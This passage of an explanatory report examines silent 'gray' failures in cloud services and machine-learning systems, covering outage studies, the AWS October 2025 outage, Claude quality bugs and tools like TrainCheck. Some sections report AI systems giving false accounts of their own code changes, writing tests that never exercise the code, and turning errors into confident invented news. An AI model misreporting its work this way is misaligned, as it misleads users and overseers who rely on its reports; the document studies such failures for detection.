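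The ZooKeeper leader's heartbeats were true, since a heartbeat indicates only that a process is alive, but the followers' software drew the wrong conclusion from them. The failure may look Byzantine because followers and clients received such different evidence. Azure's gateways in September 2026 were closer to Byzantine, since they registered as ready for traffic before they had loaded their routes. A failure can also change from one kind to another. In the ZooKeeper incident with the corrupted packet, a message with false content stopped a thread, and from then on the leader simply failed to process requests.

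Most partial failures don't seem to involve wrong answers, since only 15 of the 100 that Lou, Huang and Smith studied were silent. Adding a fourth machine is an expensive way to deal with failures that don't produce wrong answers, but one part of Castro and Liskov's design would help with many of them. If a client gets no answer in time, it sends its request to every machine, and the backups replace the primary if the request still makes no progress. They judge the primary by whether it does its work, not by its heartbeats. This rule needs only three machines and would have removed the stuck ZooKeeper leader.

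## What studies of outages show about time to detection and diagnosis

A better failure detector shortens an outage only by the time engineers would otherwise have spent unaware of it. Companies measure this delay by dividing each incident into stages and timing each one.

### The stages of an incident

Martin Check, a reliability manager at Microsoft Azure, explains the company's incident metrics in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping a service running. In a hypothetical outage, customers' requests begin to fail at 9:00, an alarm reaches an operator at 9:20, and the right engineer joins at 9:35. The engineer finds the cause at 10:05 and moves traffic away from the faulty machines at 10:15, which ends the harm to customers.

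The *time to detect* is 20 minutes, the *time to engage* is 15, and the *time to fix* is 40. Together they make up the *time to mitigate*, 75 minutes. Diagnosis, the search for the cause, takes the first 30 minutes of the time to fix and isn't measured separately. Repair comes later, when engineers correct the underlying bug or change a procedure so that the outage won't recur or will be shorter next time. Gray's "time to repair" in the availability formula ends when the service works again, so it is closer to Azure's time to mitigate.

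Azure measures detection time from when customers first feel the effect, even if no monitor noticed. If it measured from the first alarm, a gray failure that monitors missed for five hours would have a detection time of zero. But someone has to work out the real start afterwards, and a failure that nobody reports gets no start time.

### How often monitors miss a failure

*Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed figures, drawn from incidents at 306 Microsoft services in 2022. Monitors reported 96.7 percent of the incidents, and the rest came from customers, engineers or an unknown source. Incidents reported by customers took about 10.7 times as long to detect, on average, as those caught by monitors, even after the researchers removed the most extreme values. One in ten took more than 46 times as long. Check gives a similar factor of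 ten for Azure.

These incidents are rare, but they account for much of the total delay in detection. If 3.3 percent of incidents take ten times as long to detect as the others, they make up about a quarter of the total undetected time.

Customer-reported incidents also took 3.75 times as long to mitigate. Earlier detection would probably not remove all of that difference, because a fault that is hard to detect may also be hard to fix. And if the researchers measured mitigation time from the start of the harm, as Azure does, it includes the delay in detection, which accounts for part of the difference.

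The 96.7 percent figure also overstates how well monitors detect failures. It includes minor incidents and alarms that no engineer ever investigated, which made up a large share of incidents at some services. Each pointless alarm raises the percentage because it counts as an incident detected by a monitor.

Monitors did much worse on severe incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 of them in Microsoft Teams. The engineer Andrey Satarin lists the paper's figures in slides for a talk of the same name (Satarin, 2023). Monitoring worked in 52 percent of the incidents and failed in 36 percent, and the researchers couldn't tell in the other 12 percent. The most common reason for failure was a bug in the monitor, which accounted for 10.5 percent of all incidents. Another 8.6 percent had no monitor, and in a further 8.6 percent the system didn't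 collect the necessary data. The slides don't give the share of incidents that users reported first.

Ghosh and colleagues excluded about 35 percent of the original incidents, an implied 82 or so, because their postmortems were incomplete. The true rate of monitoring failure could therefore range from about 24 percent, if monitoring worked in all of those incidents and all the unclear cases, to about 66 percent, if it failed in all of them.

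A much higher estimate of the share of incidents that customers discover first comes from a 2026 survey by NeuBird, which sells AI tools for running such systems and so has an interest in the result. The survey, described in Srivastava's *State of Production Reliability Report*, covered more than 1,000 IT professionals. They reported that customers discovered almost 40 percent of incidents first, and 78 percent said their organizations had experienced an incident in which no alarm went off. The 78 percent figure can be true even if monitors catch most incidents. An organization whose monitors catch 96.7 percent of incidents has a 78 percent chance of at least one miss after only 45 incidents. The 40 percent figure is based on survey answers, which are weaker evidence than a count from incident records.

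### What was wrong with the monitors

To find out why monitors missed incidents, Ganatra and colleagues examined repair items, the tasks that engineers set themselves after an incident. They labelled 200 by hand, and then checked 400 more labels that the language model GPT-3.5 had suggested. After they dropped unclear items, 579 remained:

| Gap in monitoring | Share of repair items | How often the incident became an outage |
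|---|---|---|
| No monitor for that situation | 40% | 26% |
| Missing or unsuitable measurements | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong alarm rule, such as a threshold set too high | 13% | 41% |
| Monitor that covered too little | 10% | 35% |
| Poor instructions for the engineer on call | 6% | 43% |
| Faulty monitor configuration | 6% | 27% |

(The remaining 6 percent turned out not to concern monitoring.)

Incidents with a wrong alarm rule became outages more often than incidents with no monitor. One possible reason is that a team with a monitor treats a lack of alarms as evidence that the service is healthy, which lets a gray failure persist. But services with many users may also have more monitors, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

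In many outages, a monitor detected the problem early but raised only a low-severity alarm. The engineer on call had no explanation of what the alarm meant and did nothing until the problem grew. By Azure's definition, such an incident has a short time to detect, even though the engineer responded late.

Almost half of the monitors that engineers added checked for something specific to one service. Only 29 percent tested general health, such as whether the service responds and how quickly. This supports the view that no standard set of checks would catch most of these failures.

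Ganatra and colleagues also looked separately at services for machine-learning computation and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The only gaps they found there were missing monitors and poor instructions. The new monitors covered capacity and the other services that the machine-learning services depended on. The data are from 2022, when language models were used far less than they are now, so they are a weak guide to current AI services.

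*The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites more recent counts from AI training. ByteDance had 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months. Implicit failures, which have no clear error, were 13 percent of the total. The paper also cites 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 at Meta, or about one every three hours. That count excludes faults that slowed the job or damaged its results without stopping it.

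### What delays diagnosis

Once engineers know about a failure, the evidence they need is often already in the logs. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems, including Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Users had reported all of them, so the sample can't show how often monitors missed a failure. In 76 percent of cases, the system had logged an explicit error message about the failure. But when the researchers reproduced 73 of the failures with as little activity as possible, the median failure produced 824 log messages, and a busy production system would produce far more.

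The programs had often detected the error but handled it badly. Of the 48 failures that affected all or most users, 44 began with an error that need not have been serious. In a quarter of the 48, the code meant to handle the error did nothing or only logged it.

One such mistake lost data in HBase, which splits a section of a table in two when the section grows too large. HBase had already deleted its record of the old section when a file system fault made the split fail. Retrying would have been enough, but HBase logged "split failed" and carried on without the new sections. Anyone who read that line would have known immediately what was wrong.

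In another system, the code for handling a rare error contained little more than a "TODO" comment. After a restart triggered the error, a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the stuck programs. Yuan and colleagues built a simple tool that looks for such patterns and found 121 new bugs in nine systems. They estimate that the tool would have prevented more than 30 percent of the 48 worst failures.

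These figures don't show how often error-handling code is faulty because, as in the studies of network partitions, the sample contains only reported failures.

Engineers can also end many outages before they have a full diagnosis. About 40 percent of the Teams incidents came from bugs in code or configuration, but engineers ended nearly 80 percent of all incidents without fixing code or configuration. Most often they restored an earlier version (22 percent) or changed the infrastructure, for example by adding capacity (21 percent). According to Satarin, a complex cause was the main reason for slow mitigation in only 7 percent of incidents. Poor documentation, slow deployment and manual work together accounted for 30 percent, though the reason was unclear in another 28 percent.

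Slow hardware, by contrast, often took weeks or months to diagnose. A worn disk can't be rolled back to an earlier version, and a slow disk brings in fewer engineers than a severe outage in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Restoring an earlier version is less useful when the faulty change is old, as Microsoft found in its 365 outage of November 2026. A fault can stay hidden that long if it appears only when a system grows. Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, spent more than a year searching over 199,000 issue reports and identified 444 such faults in ten systems. One fault was in code that logged the status of all machines leaving a cluster as one block of text. With 2,000 or more such machines, the text filled the available memory and the program crashed.

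Only 98 of the new study's 444 faults depended on the number of machines. Another 330 depended on the amount of data or work, which engineers can increase on a small cluster. The study's result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with that of Yuan and colleagues, who could trigger 98 percent of failures with three machines or fewer. The new study's detection tool runs on one machine and fully identified 36 of 55 known faults.

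### When recovery fails too

Large services have replicas and automatic failover, so many faults should never become outages. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) investigated why faults still cause outages, using 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They found these outages by searching the web for news of one for every service and every month, and reading the first 30 results of each search.

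"Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?", a study of service outages, concludes that redundancy works only if the system detects the fault, switches over correctly and has a working backup to switch to. Each of these conditions went unmet in some of the outages. Amazon's S3 team, for example, monitored the number of reads and writes but not the number of requests to verify customers' identities, and a surge of these verification requests overloaded the service. In other cases, backup generators didn't start, or the main and spare network devices had the same memory bug.

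The study doesn't give the share of outages that monitors missed or users noticed first, and the public reports it used were often incomplete. About 69 percent of the reports gave the outage's duration, 40 percent its cause and 24 percent how engineers ended it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's unusually detailed account of its outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, describes several recovery systems that failed one after another. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services in Northern Virginia depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses.

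One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses for DynamoDB. Another program, the Enactor, puts the latest plan into DNS. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so that if one fails the others can continue. Before it starts, each Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in use.

That night, one Enactor passed this check but then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The first then wrote its outdated plan over the new one, and the second deleted that plan because it was old. This left DynamoDB's main domain name with no addresses. The deletion also blocked all three Enactors from making further updates, so the automation couldn't repair the damage.

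AWS gives these times, all in Pacific time:

| Time | State of the service | What engineers knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | New connections to DynamoDB fail | Began to investigate at once |
| 12:38 a.m. | Connections still fail | Identified DNS as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Some internal services can connect | Had repaired important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | DynamoDB's addresses are back, but new virtual machines don't start | Had fixed the original fault and now faced an overload with no standard recovery procedure |
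| 4:14 a.m. | New virtual machines still don't start | Limited incoming work and began selective restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | New machines start, but many requests still fail | Had cleared the overload |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some load balancers begin to cause connection errors | No alarm yet |
| 6:52 a.m. | Connection errors continue | Monitors detected the load-balancer problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | The extra connection errors end | Switched off automatic failover |
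| 1:50 p.m. | Virtual machines start and connect normally | Had removed the temporary limits |
| 2:20 p.m. | Official end of the event | |

Diagnosing the DNS fault took 50 minutes, and restoring the addresses took another 107. But the event lasted 14 and a half hours, and more than 80 percent of that time came after the original fault was gone.

The overload after 2:25 a.m. came from the program that manages AWS's physical servers. It has to check each server every few minutes to keep a lease, a temporary right to manage it. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases ran out during the first part of the outage. When the database returned, the program had so many leases to renew that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt created more work. The overload was a metastable failure because it sustained itself after the database problem that triggered it was fixed.

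The physical servers were fine, but the system doesn't place new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Customers therefore received errors about "insufficient capacity", which wrongly suggested a hardware shortage.

The system that sends network settings to new machines had its own backlog. From 6:21 a.m., some machines started successfully but couldn't yet communicate, so a monitor that counted successful starts would have missed the problem.

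The same delay caused the load balancers' health checks to fail incorrectly, which led to the removal of healthy capacity. Monitors took 82 minutes to detect the problem, a third of the time from its start until engineers ended the errors. From 7:04 a.m., the failed checks also caused automation to shut down machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, which left Lambda short of capacity.

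Customers had also lost one way to report trouble. AWS's support centre moved to another region as designed, but it locked out legitimate users for almost three hours because a component that supplies account information was sending it invalid responses. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that component if a request failed, but hadn't planned for invalid responses.

Some customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large data sets, had unusable clusters for almost 14 hours after the event had officially ended. Redshift replaces servers whose credentials expire, but it couldn't start replacements during the outage. AWS restored the last of the affected clusters at 4:05 a.m. on October 21.

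AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, improve its tests of the server manager's recovery, and limit incoming work when queues grow. These measures should make the next recovery safer, but none of the specific changes AWS listed would shorten the 82 minutes.

### Status pages and the public record

Providers use status pages to tell customers which services are working. If a status page relies on the provider's own monitors, it will show a gray failure as normal service. In the Azure language-model failure of March 2026, a page that relied on Microsoft's monitors would have shown the problem at least 59 minutes after users began to experience it.

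Status pages are also poor historical records. Gunawi and colleagues found that many gave little detail about causes and some made old incidents hard to find. Independent sites that collect users' complaints mostly recorded when an outage began, not how long it lasted.

Providers' full reports contain more information, but providers choose which outages to report. AWS promises a public summary when an issue affects customers broadly and significantly and meets a further condition, such as affecting a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. A gray failure that ruins the service for one customer in a thousand would not qualify. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that providers usually give little or no explanation and sometimes don't admit outages at all. News coverage is also biased toward popular services.

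Mandatory reporting of outages above a fixed threshold would reduce both problems, though Uptime Institute thought such a requirement unlikely. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that no public body evaluates the reliability of cloud services, as some do for cars. The archive collects availability data in one open place, which makes services easier to compare, but it can't include data that no provider or user recorded. For gray failures, a reporting threshold would also have to count the customers who were badly affected, not just measure the average effect.

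Failures that nobody noticed are harder to study. Engineers can cause faults on purpose and measure how long detection takes, as in the tests of Panorama and OmegaGen, or search old records for damage that matches no incident report, as Deepview did at Azure.

Engineers can also estimate how many failures went unnoticed by comparing two lists, as ecologists do when they count animals. If monitors catch 80 failures and customers report 50, with 40 on both lists, then monitors caught 80 percent of the failures that customers reported. If they caught the same share of all failures, the total is probably about 100. The two lists together contain 90, so about 10 went unnoticed. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but a small fault that monitors miss may also escape most customers, so the real number is likely to be higher.

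Labels for causes are unreliable because one outage can have several causes. Gunawi and colleagues gave a 2014 Azure outage four labels (human error, configuration, upgrade and bug) because an operator wrongly applied a configuration change everywhere during an update, which exposed a software defect. They found human error in only 4 percent of the outages with a known cause, because they used that label only when a report stated it. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) quotes an estimate of 85 percent for data-centre outages. These figures are so far apart that the definitions must differ as well as the samples. A published timeline like the one from AWS doesn't require choosing a single cause, and other researchers can apply their own labels to it.

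In the Teams study, 42 percent of the incidents that current monitors can't detect came from failures in other services. That is three of only about seven incidents, so the percentage may be misleading.

Even inside a company, engineers decide what a postmortem includes. Check found that some Azure services kept up with their repair items but did not become more reliable. Their engineers had skipped postmortems or listed too few repair items, so the problems never entered the records. Azure now compares each incident's times with its targets and counts a missing repair item if detection took too long and the postmortem contains no task to improve it.

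## Machine-learning systems that degrade while their monitors report no fault

A machine-learning model can give wrong answers without responding late or returning an error. Most monitors check whether a service responds, how quickly, and with what status code. A model calculates an output from any input of the right shape, so it still responds quickly and in the correct format when the input is nonsense or part of the model is damaged. A database can report that a record doesn't exist, but a model's calculation doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

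Checking a model's answers is also hard. A bank may need years to learn whether its model approved the right loans, and two good replies from a language model to the same question can differ in almost every word.

### Where the wrong answers come from

A model can degrade when its input data changes. Suppose an online shop trains a model to detect fraud at a time when most of its foreign orders are fraudulent, and then starts advertising abroad. The model keeps rejecting foreign orders, most of which are now honest. Each rejection is a valid response, and the shop never finds out what a rejected customer would have done.

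A model can also receive a broken feature (one of its input values). If the shop's model uses an account's age in days, and another program starts sending it in hours, a ten-day-old account looks 240 days old. Both numbers are plausible, so the input still passes format checks, but new accounts look established and more fraud gets through.

A third cause is a mismatch between training a model and serving it, which means running it to answer requests. The two jobs often use different software. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. In one case, the training software ignored the token, or unit of text, that ends a reply, so GLM-5.3-Flash didn't learn to stop. In another, two training programs left out one of a model's internal tables when they exported it for serving.

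Software mistakes, like defective processors, can disrupt training while the loss falls as usual. When one program loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for further training, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 "experts", or specialized sub-networks. The matrices were square, so their shape did not change. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's checks for stable training. In another run, the loss looked normal even though 92 percent of the sampled weights (the numbers a model learns) that should have changed in a step did not.

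Wen and colleagues found 61 problems in two months, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the whole-run checks. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to detect 29 of the 32. The team was testing newly released models on software that had only just begun supporting them, so these counts are weak evidence of how often problems occur in established training systems.

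The last cause is a fault in the serving software, which sends each request to a server, runs the model and chooses each token of the reply. This software depends on a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls such compilers a critical but understudied part of AI systems.

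### How an average hides the fault

If 1 percent of requests lose half their quality and the rest are unaffected, average quality falls by only 0.5 percent:

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

Suppose a service normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly. With this fault, it answers 40 percent correctly on the affected requests and 79.6 percent overall, a drop of 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the score typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance, about three times the drop. It would take about 40,000 questions to make the drop twice as large as the random variation.

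A hundred questions would be enough to reveal the fault if they all went to the affected group, because the score would be about 40 percent instead of 80. Engineers can find a server that returns errors in the same way, by grouping the errors by server. Here there are no errors to count, so they have to score the answers and guess whether to group them by chip type, software version, conversation length or something else. A larger test doesn't help if none of its questions reach the faulty servers.

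### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Three such faults, overlapping in time, affected Anthropic's language model Claude in the summer of 2025. The table combines the account in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) with dates from Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) and symptoms from The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

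| Fault | Effect | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error involving the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, August 5 to September 4, increasing from August 29 |
| Wrong settings on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Odd characters or broken code in replies | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
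| Hidden bug in the compiler for TPU chips | Poorer choices among possible outputs | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

(The status page doesn't name the faults. The first row's dates are for a bug in Sonnet 4 that best matches the routing error. The page also lists a bug in Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5, and later added Opus 3.)

The routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. If requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent ten in that hour had a more than 80 percent chance of at least one going to the wrong server. InfoQ gives no comparable share for the other two faults, and the status page says only that the first bug affected a small percentage of requests over the whole month.

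The compiler bug could make a reply worse while leaving it fluent. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token at each step. The serving software then chooses among the most likely ones, sometimes using an approximate method to find them faster. The bug broke this method. If the method misses the most likely token, the software picks another, and the model continues the sentence from there.

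From late August, programmers complained about Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), one wrote that Claude had "ignored its own plan and messed up the code". Others reported that it gave false accounts of its changes, or wrote tests that never called the code they were meant to test. Some suspected Anthropic of reducing quality to save money, which the company denied. Others blamed the users, whose conversations or programs might have grown too long.

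Such complaints are hard to interpret because users also make them when no one has found a fault. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse. OpenAI denied any major change, and many people attributed the complaints to rising expectations. Anthropic opened a public incident only in the first week of September, about four weeks after the earliest fault began. It credited detailed user reports with helping to find the bugs.

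Anthropic's own evaluations (sets of test tasks for a model) did not catch the faults at first, partly because the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and a test on one kind can't reveal a fault on another. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates, and the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, to be run in more places, which suggests that the existing ones were too coarse and covered too little of the service. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy.

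InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, who thought the company should have relied less on evaluations and more on unit tests. His criticism is strongest for the compiler bug, because engineers can calculate the most likely tokens exactly and compare them with the approximate result, without judging the quality of any text.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

A similar episode followed in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

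On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The change was deliberate, so it is only loosely a fault. OpenAI's 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering was also a planned release.

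The second change did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can consider why it made each edit. From March 26, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.

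The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions engineers tried. Once they began looking, they took more than a week to find the cause. Each deletion also forced the service to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Monitoring cache use by session might therefore have caught the bug without any need to assess the answers.

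The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep replies short, which had shown no loss of quality in several weeks of tests. A broader set of evaluations then found a 3 percent drop in scores on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Both models tested showed the drop, which makes it less likely to be a chance result among many evaluations.

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not tell the reports from the normal variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This kind of measurement can reveal a change in behaviour without anyone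 knowing the right answer to any task, though it can't show by itself that the new behaviour is worse. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's analysis, although the symptoms match.

These faults are harder to notice in automated work, where a program passes each answer to the next step. The program may build several more steps on a poor answer that a programmer could have corrected immediately after seeing it.

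### How TrainCheck learns rules from healthy training runs

During training, an error can go unnoticed for days because the model has no users yet. BLOOM-176B, a large language model from 2022, took three and a half months to train on 384 processors. Most of its layers were too large for one processor, so engineers divided each of them among several. They kept some small layers whole and put an identical copy on each processor in a group.

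At every training step, the software calculates how much to change each weight and limits changes that are too large. A bug made it apply this limit to the small layers only on the first processor, so the processors' copies of those layers slowly drifted apart. The program raised no error, and the loss looked normal. Engineers found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. Otherwise, they would have discovered it only when they merged the copies to use the model.

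A rule that the copies must always match would have exposed the bug almost at once. TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, finds such rules automatically. (One of its creators is Peng Huang, who defined gray failure.) It works in four steps:

1. It records the function calls and weights of a training program that is known to work. To save space, it stores a short code calculated from each set of weights instead of the weights themselves.
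2. It fills in general templates, such as "these two values are equal", "this call always causes that change" or "these calls happen in this order", with the calls and values in the record.
3. It separates the cases in which a candidate rule held from those in which it didn't, and looks for a condition that tells them apart. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
4. During a new training job, it checks each rule whenever the rule's condition applies, and reports any violation.

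The third step matters most. In the BLOOM example, the candidate rule "two sets of weights are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most of the weights were different pieces of a divided layer. A tool that kept only usually true rules would have discarded it. But the rule always held for undivided layers on different processors of a group, so TrainCheck kept it with that condition. A run on two processors was enough to learn the rule and its condition.

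Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 reproduced real-world silent errors. It caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and similar signals together caught two, both in cases where the model had stopped learning altogether. For 10 of the 18 errors, TrainCheck's report pointed to the exact cause. The tool also helped find six new bugs.

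One of the two errors it missed made training stop too early, although every step was correct. The other damaged only the saved copy of the model.

Both the errors TrainCheck catches and the false alarms it raises depend on the examples it learns from. When it learned from five general tutorials instead of programs similar to the faulty one, it caught 76 percent of the 18 errors on average. One error involved a feature that appeared in only 1 of 15 tutorials. With rules from five or six programs of the same type, the false positive rate was below 2 percent. In one investigation that used rules from a very different program, 48 of 100 reported violations were irrelevant, though engineers could dismiss them quickly.

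The checks usually slowed training by less than 2 percent. But TrainCheck can't examine code that a compiler has optimized, or calculations in languages other than Python. Because it stores only hashes of the weights, it can detect that two sets of weights differ but can't check whether their values are sensible.

Wen and colleagues point out another weakness of learning rules from existing training code. When a program first supports a new model, all its runs share the new code, so they may all contain the same mistake. Plumbline therefore compares training with references such as the files released by the model's developer. It can't check a part that has no trusted reference yet, and it runs mainly before a long job begins. TrainCheck keeps checking during the job, so using both tools is more useful than using either alone.

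### An agent that turned an error into news

A language model can also hide a fault by writing about it as if it were information. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant as an agent, meaning that its language models use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, and some send written summaries to a messaging app. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents from eight weeks in which the system had failed while every automated check showed it as healthy. These silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

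Wu sorted the incidents by how each error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live machine behaved differently from the test machine | 1 | Malformed text stopped a monitoring script, which stayed down for seven days |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
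| A program swallowed the error or removed its cause | 5 | An alarm read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" when the real cause was a used-up quota |
| The system turned the error into believable output | 4 | A summary reported an industry crisis that had not happened |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool couldn't see the fault | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in a note, which cut short a request to a language model and caused the service to return error 400. The program logged the error, but its log messages went into the same channel as its results, so the next program stored them as findings. Another language model, instructed to find common themes in these findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a normal summary.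 The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel.

Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*, meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false output. In another case, the assistant announced the public release of a program version that existed only in the project's internal notes.

Wu presents fail-plausible behaviour as a worse form of gray failure, but it doesn't quite fit the 2017 definition, because a user who believes a false summary doesn't find the system unhealthy. Until someone doubts the text, neither the monitor nor the user detects a fault, so comparing their observations, as Panorama does for components, can't reveal it. Repeating the work on another machine might not help either, since a second language model could produce a similar false summary from the same error messages.

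Failures that produce intelligible but false output are not entirely new. The corrupted messages in Amazon's S3 outage of 2008 were also intelligible and false. In one of Wu's four cases, the misleading output came from an ordinary script. After a call to the language model failed, the script put leftover headings into a weekly review and recorded that a language model had written it. Language models add the ability to build a coherent account out of almost any input.

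A person reading the output noticed about 70 percent of the silent failures, for example because a summary looked shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, which is expected because a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident. The 70 percent is a rough figure from one system with an attentive reader, who sets aside half an hour a week to look at its output.

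For months, 67 of the system's 827 automated checks ran no code and reported success. In the 60-day backup failure, the operating system had denied access to the disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal.

Wu also found that the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would wholly or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. For 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

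All of this evidence comes from one system, on one computer, with one human operator. Anthropic's Claude helped to build the system, write the postmortems, classify the incidents and draft the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The postmortems and code are public, so outsiders can check the counts, but the grouping of incidents still depends on the judgement of the people and software that ran the system. The study also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by June.

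### An automated reader and its own failures

If a person reading the output was the best detector, a program that reads it every day might catch some of the same faults. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a program. Each morning, it applies five fixed rules to the agent's latest output. One rule checks for error codes in text meant for the user, and another checks for strong claims based on weak sources. If a rule flags a possible fault, a language model examines the text and must quote the words that show the fault. The program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the text.

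Wu tested the rules on 14 examples. They caught all six known kinds of false output and wrongly flagged none of four good texts, but they missed all four new kinds of false output, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu had written the rules from the six known incidents, so catching those shows mainly that the rules work as designed. Four good texts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Rules that wrongly flagged half of all good texts would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing all four.

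The test covered only the fixed rules, so it doesn't show whether the language model could detect a new kind of fault. That ability would rarely matter in daily use, because the language model normally receives a text only after a rule has flagged it.

Even a perfect reader would miss most of the system's failures. Wu labelled 24 incidents, including those in the June study, and 16 of them left no trace in the text, as when a job never ran. A reader could detect only three of the others fully and five partly.

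Wu first ran the reader for 26 days in a trial mode, where its verdicts had no effect. Wu wrote down the conditions for putting it into full use before looking at the trial results, and the rules for analysing the data from full use before those data came in. This was a sensible precaution, because Wu, with Claude's help, had built the reader and would also judge its verdicts and write the paper.

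The reader flagged nothing in 12 recorded days of full use. Under Wu's rules, this did not count as perfect accuracy, because accuracy can't be calculated without verdicts. The output may have been fine, or the reader may have been missing faults.

It did later prove to have missed some. On August 18, Wu noticed that a nightly summary had invented a category of source reliability and rated a social media post too highly. None of the five rules could detect this, and Wu added a sixth the same day. By August 28, the human reader had also caught a summary that took nearly all its sources from one month. By October 5, the automated reader had made 56 more daily records without flagging anything.

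The reader also had ten silent failures of its own during the study. These are some of them:

- It examined only the first 2,000 characters of a long report, saw that this sample ended in the middle of a word, and declared the report incomplete.
- Its own tests wrote false results into its real records about three times a day, for roughly two months.
- On the day it went into full use, its reports stated that its verdicts affected the system's quality scores, but they did not.
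- It twice accused a working part of the system of failing.

Wu writes that the reader's ordinary operation caught none of the ten, although one of its reports gave a clue to the first. People found most of them by inspecting the code or questioning the reader's reports. Wu first counted eight and found the other two when comparing the draft with the project's records. In September, an inspection found an eleventh, in which the reader had been examining only the last result from any source that ran several times a day.
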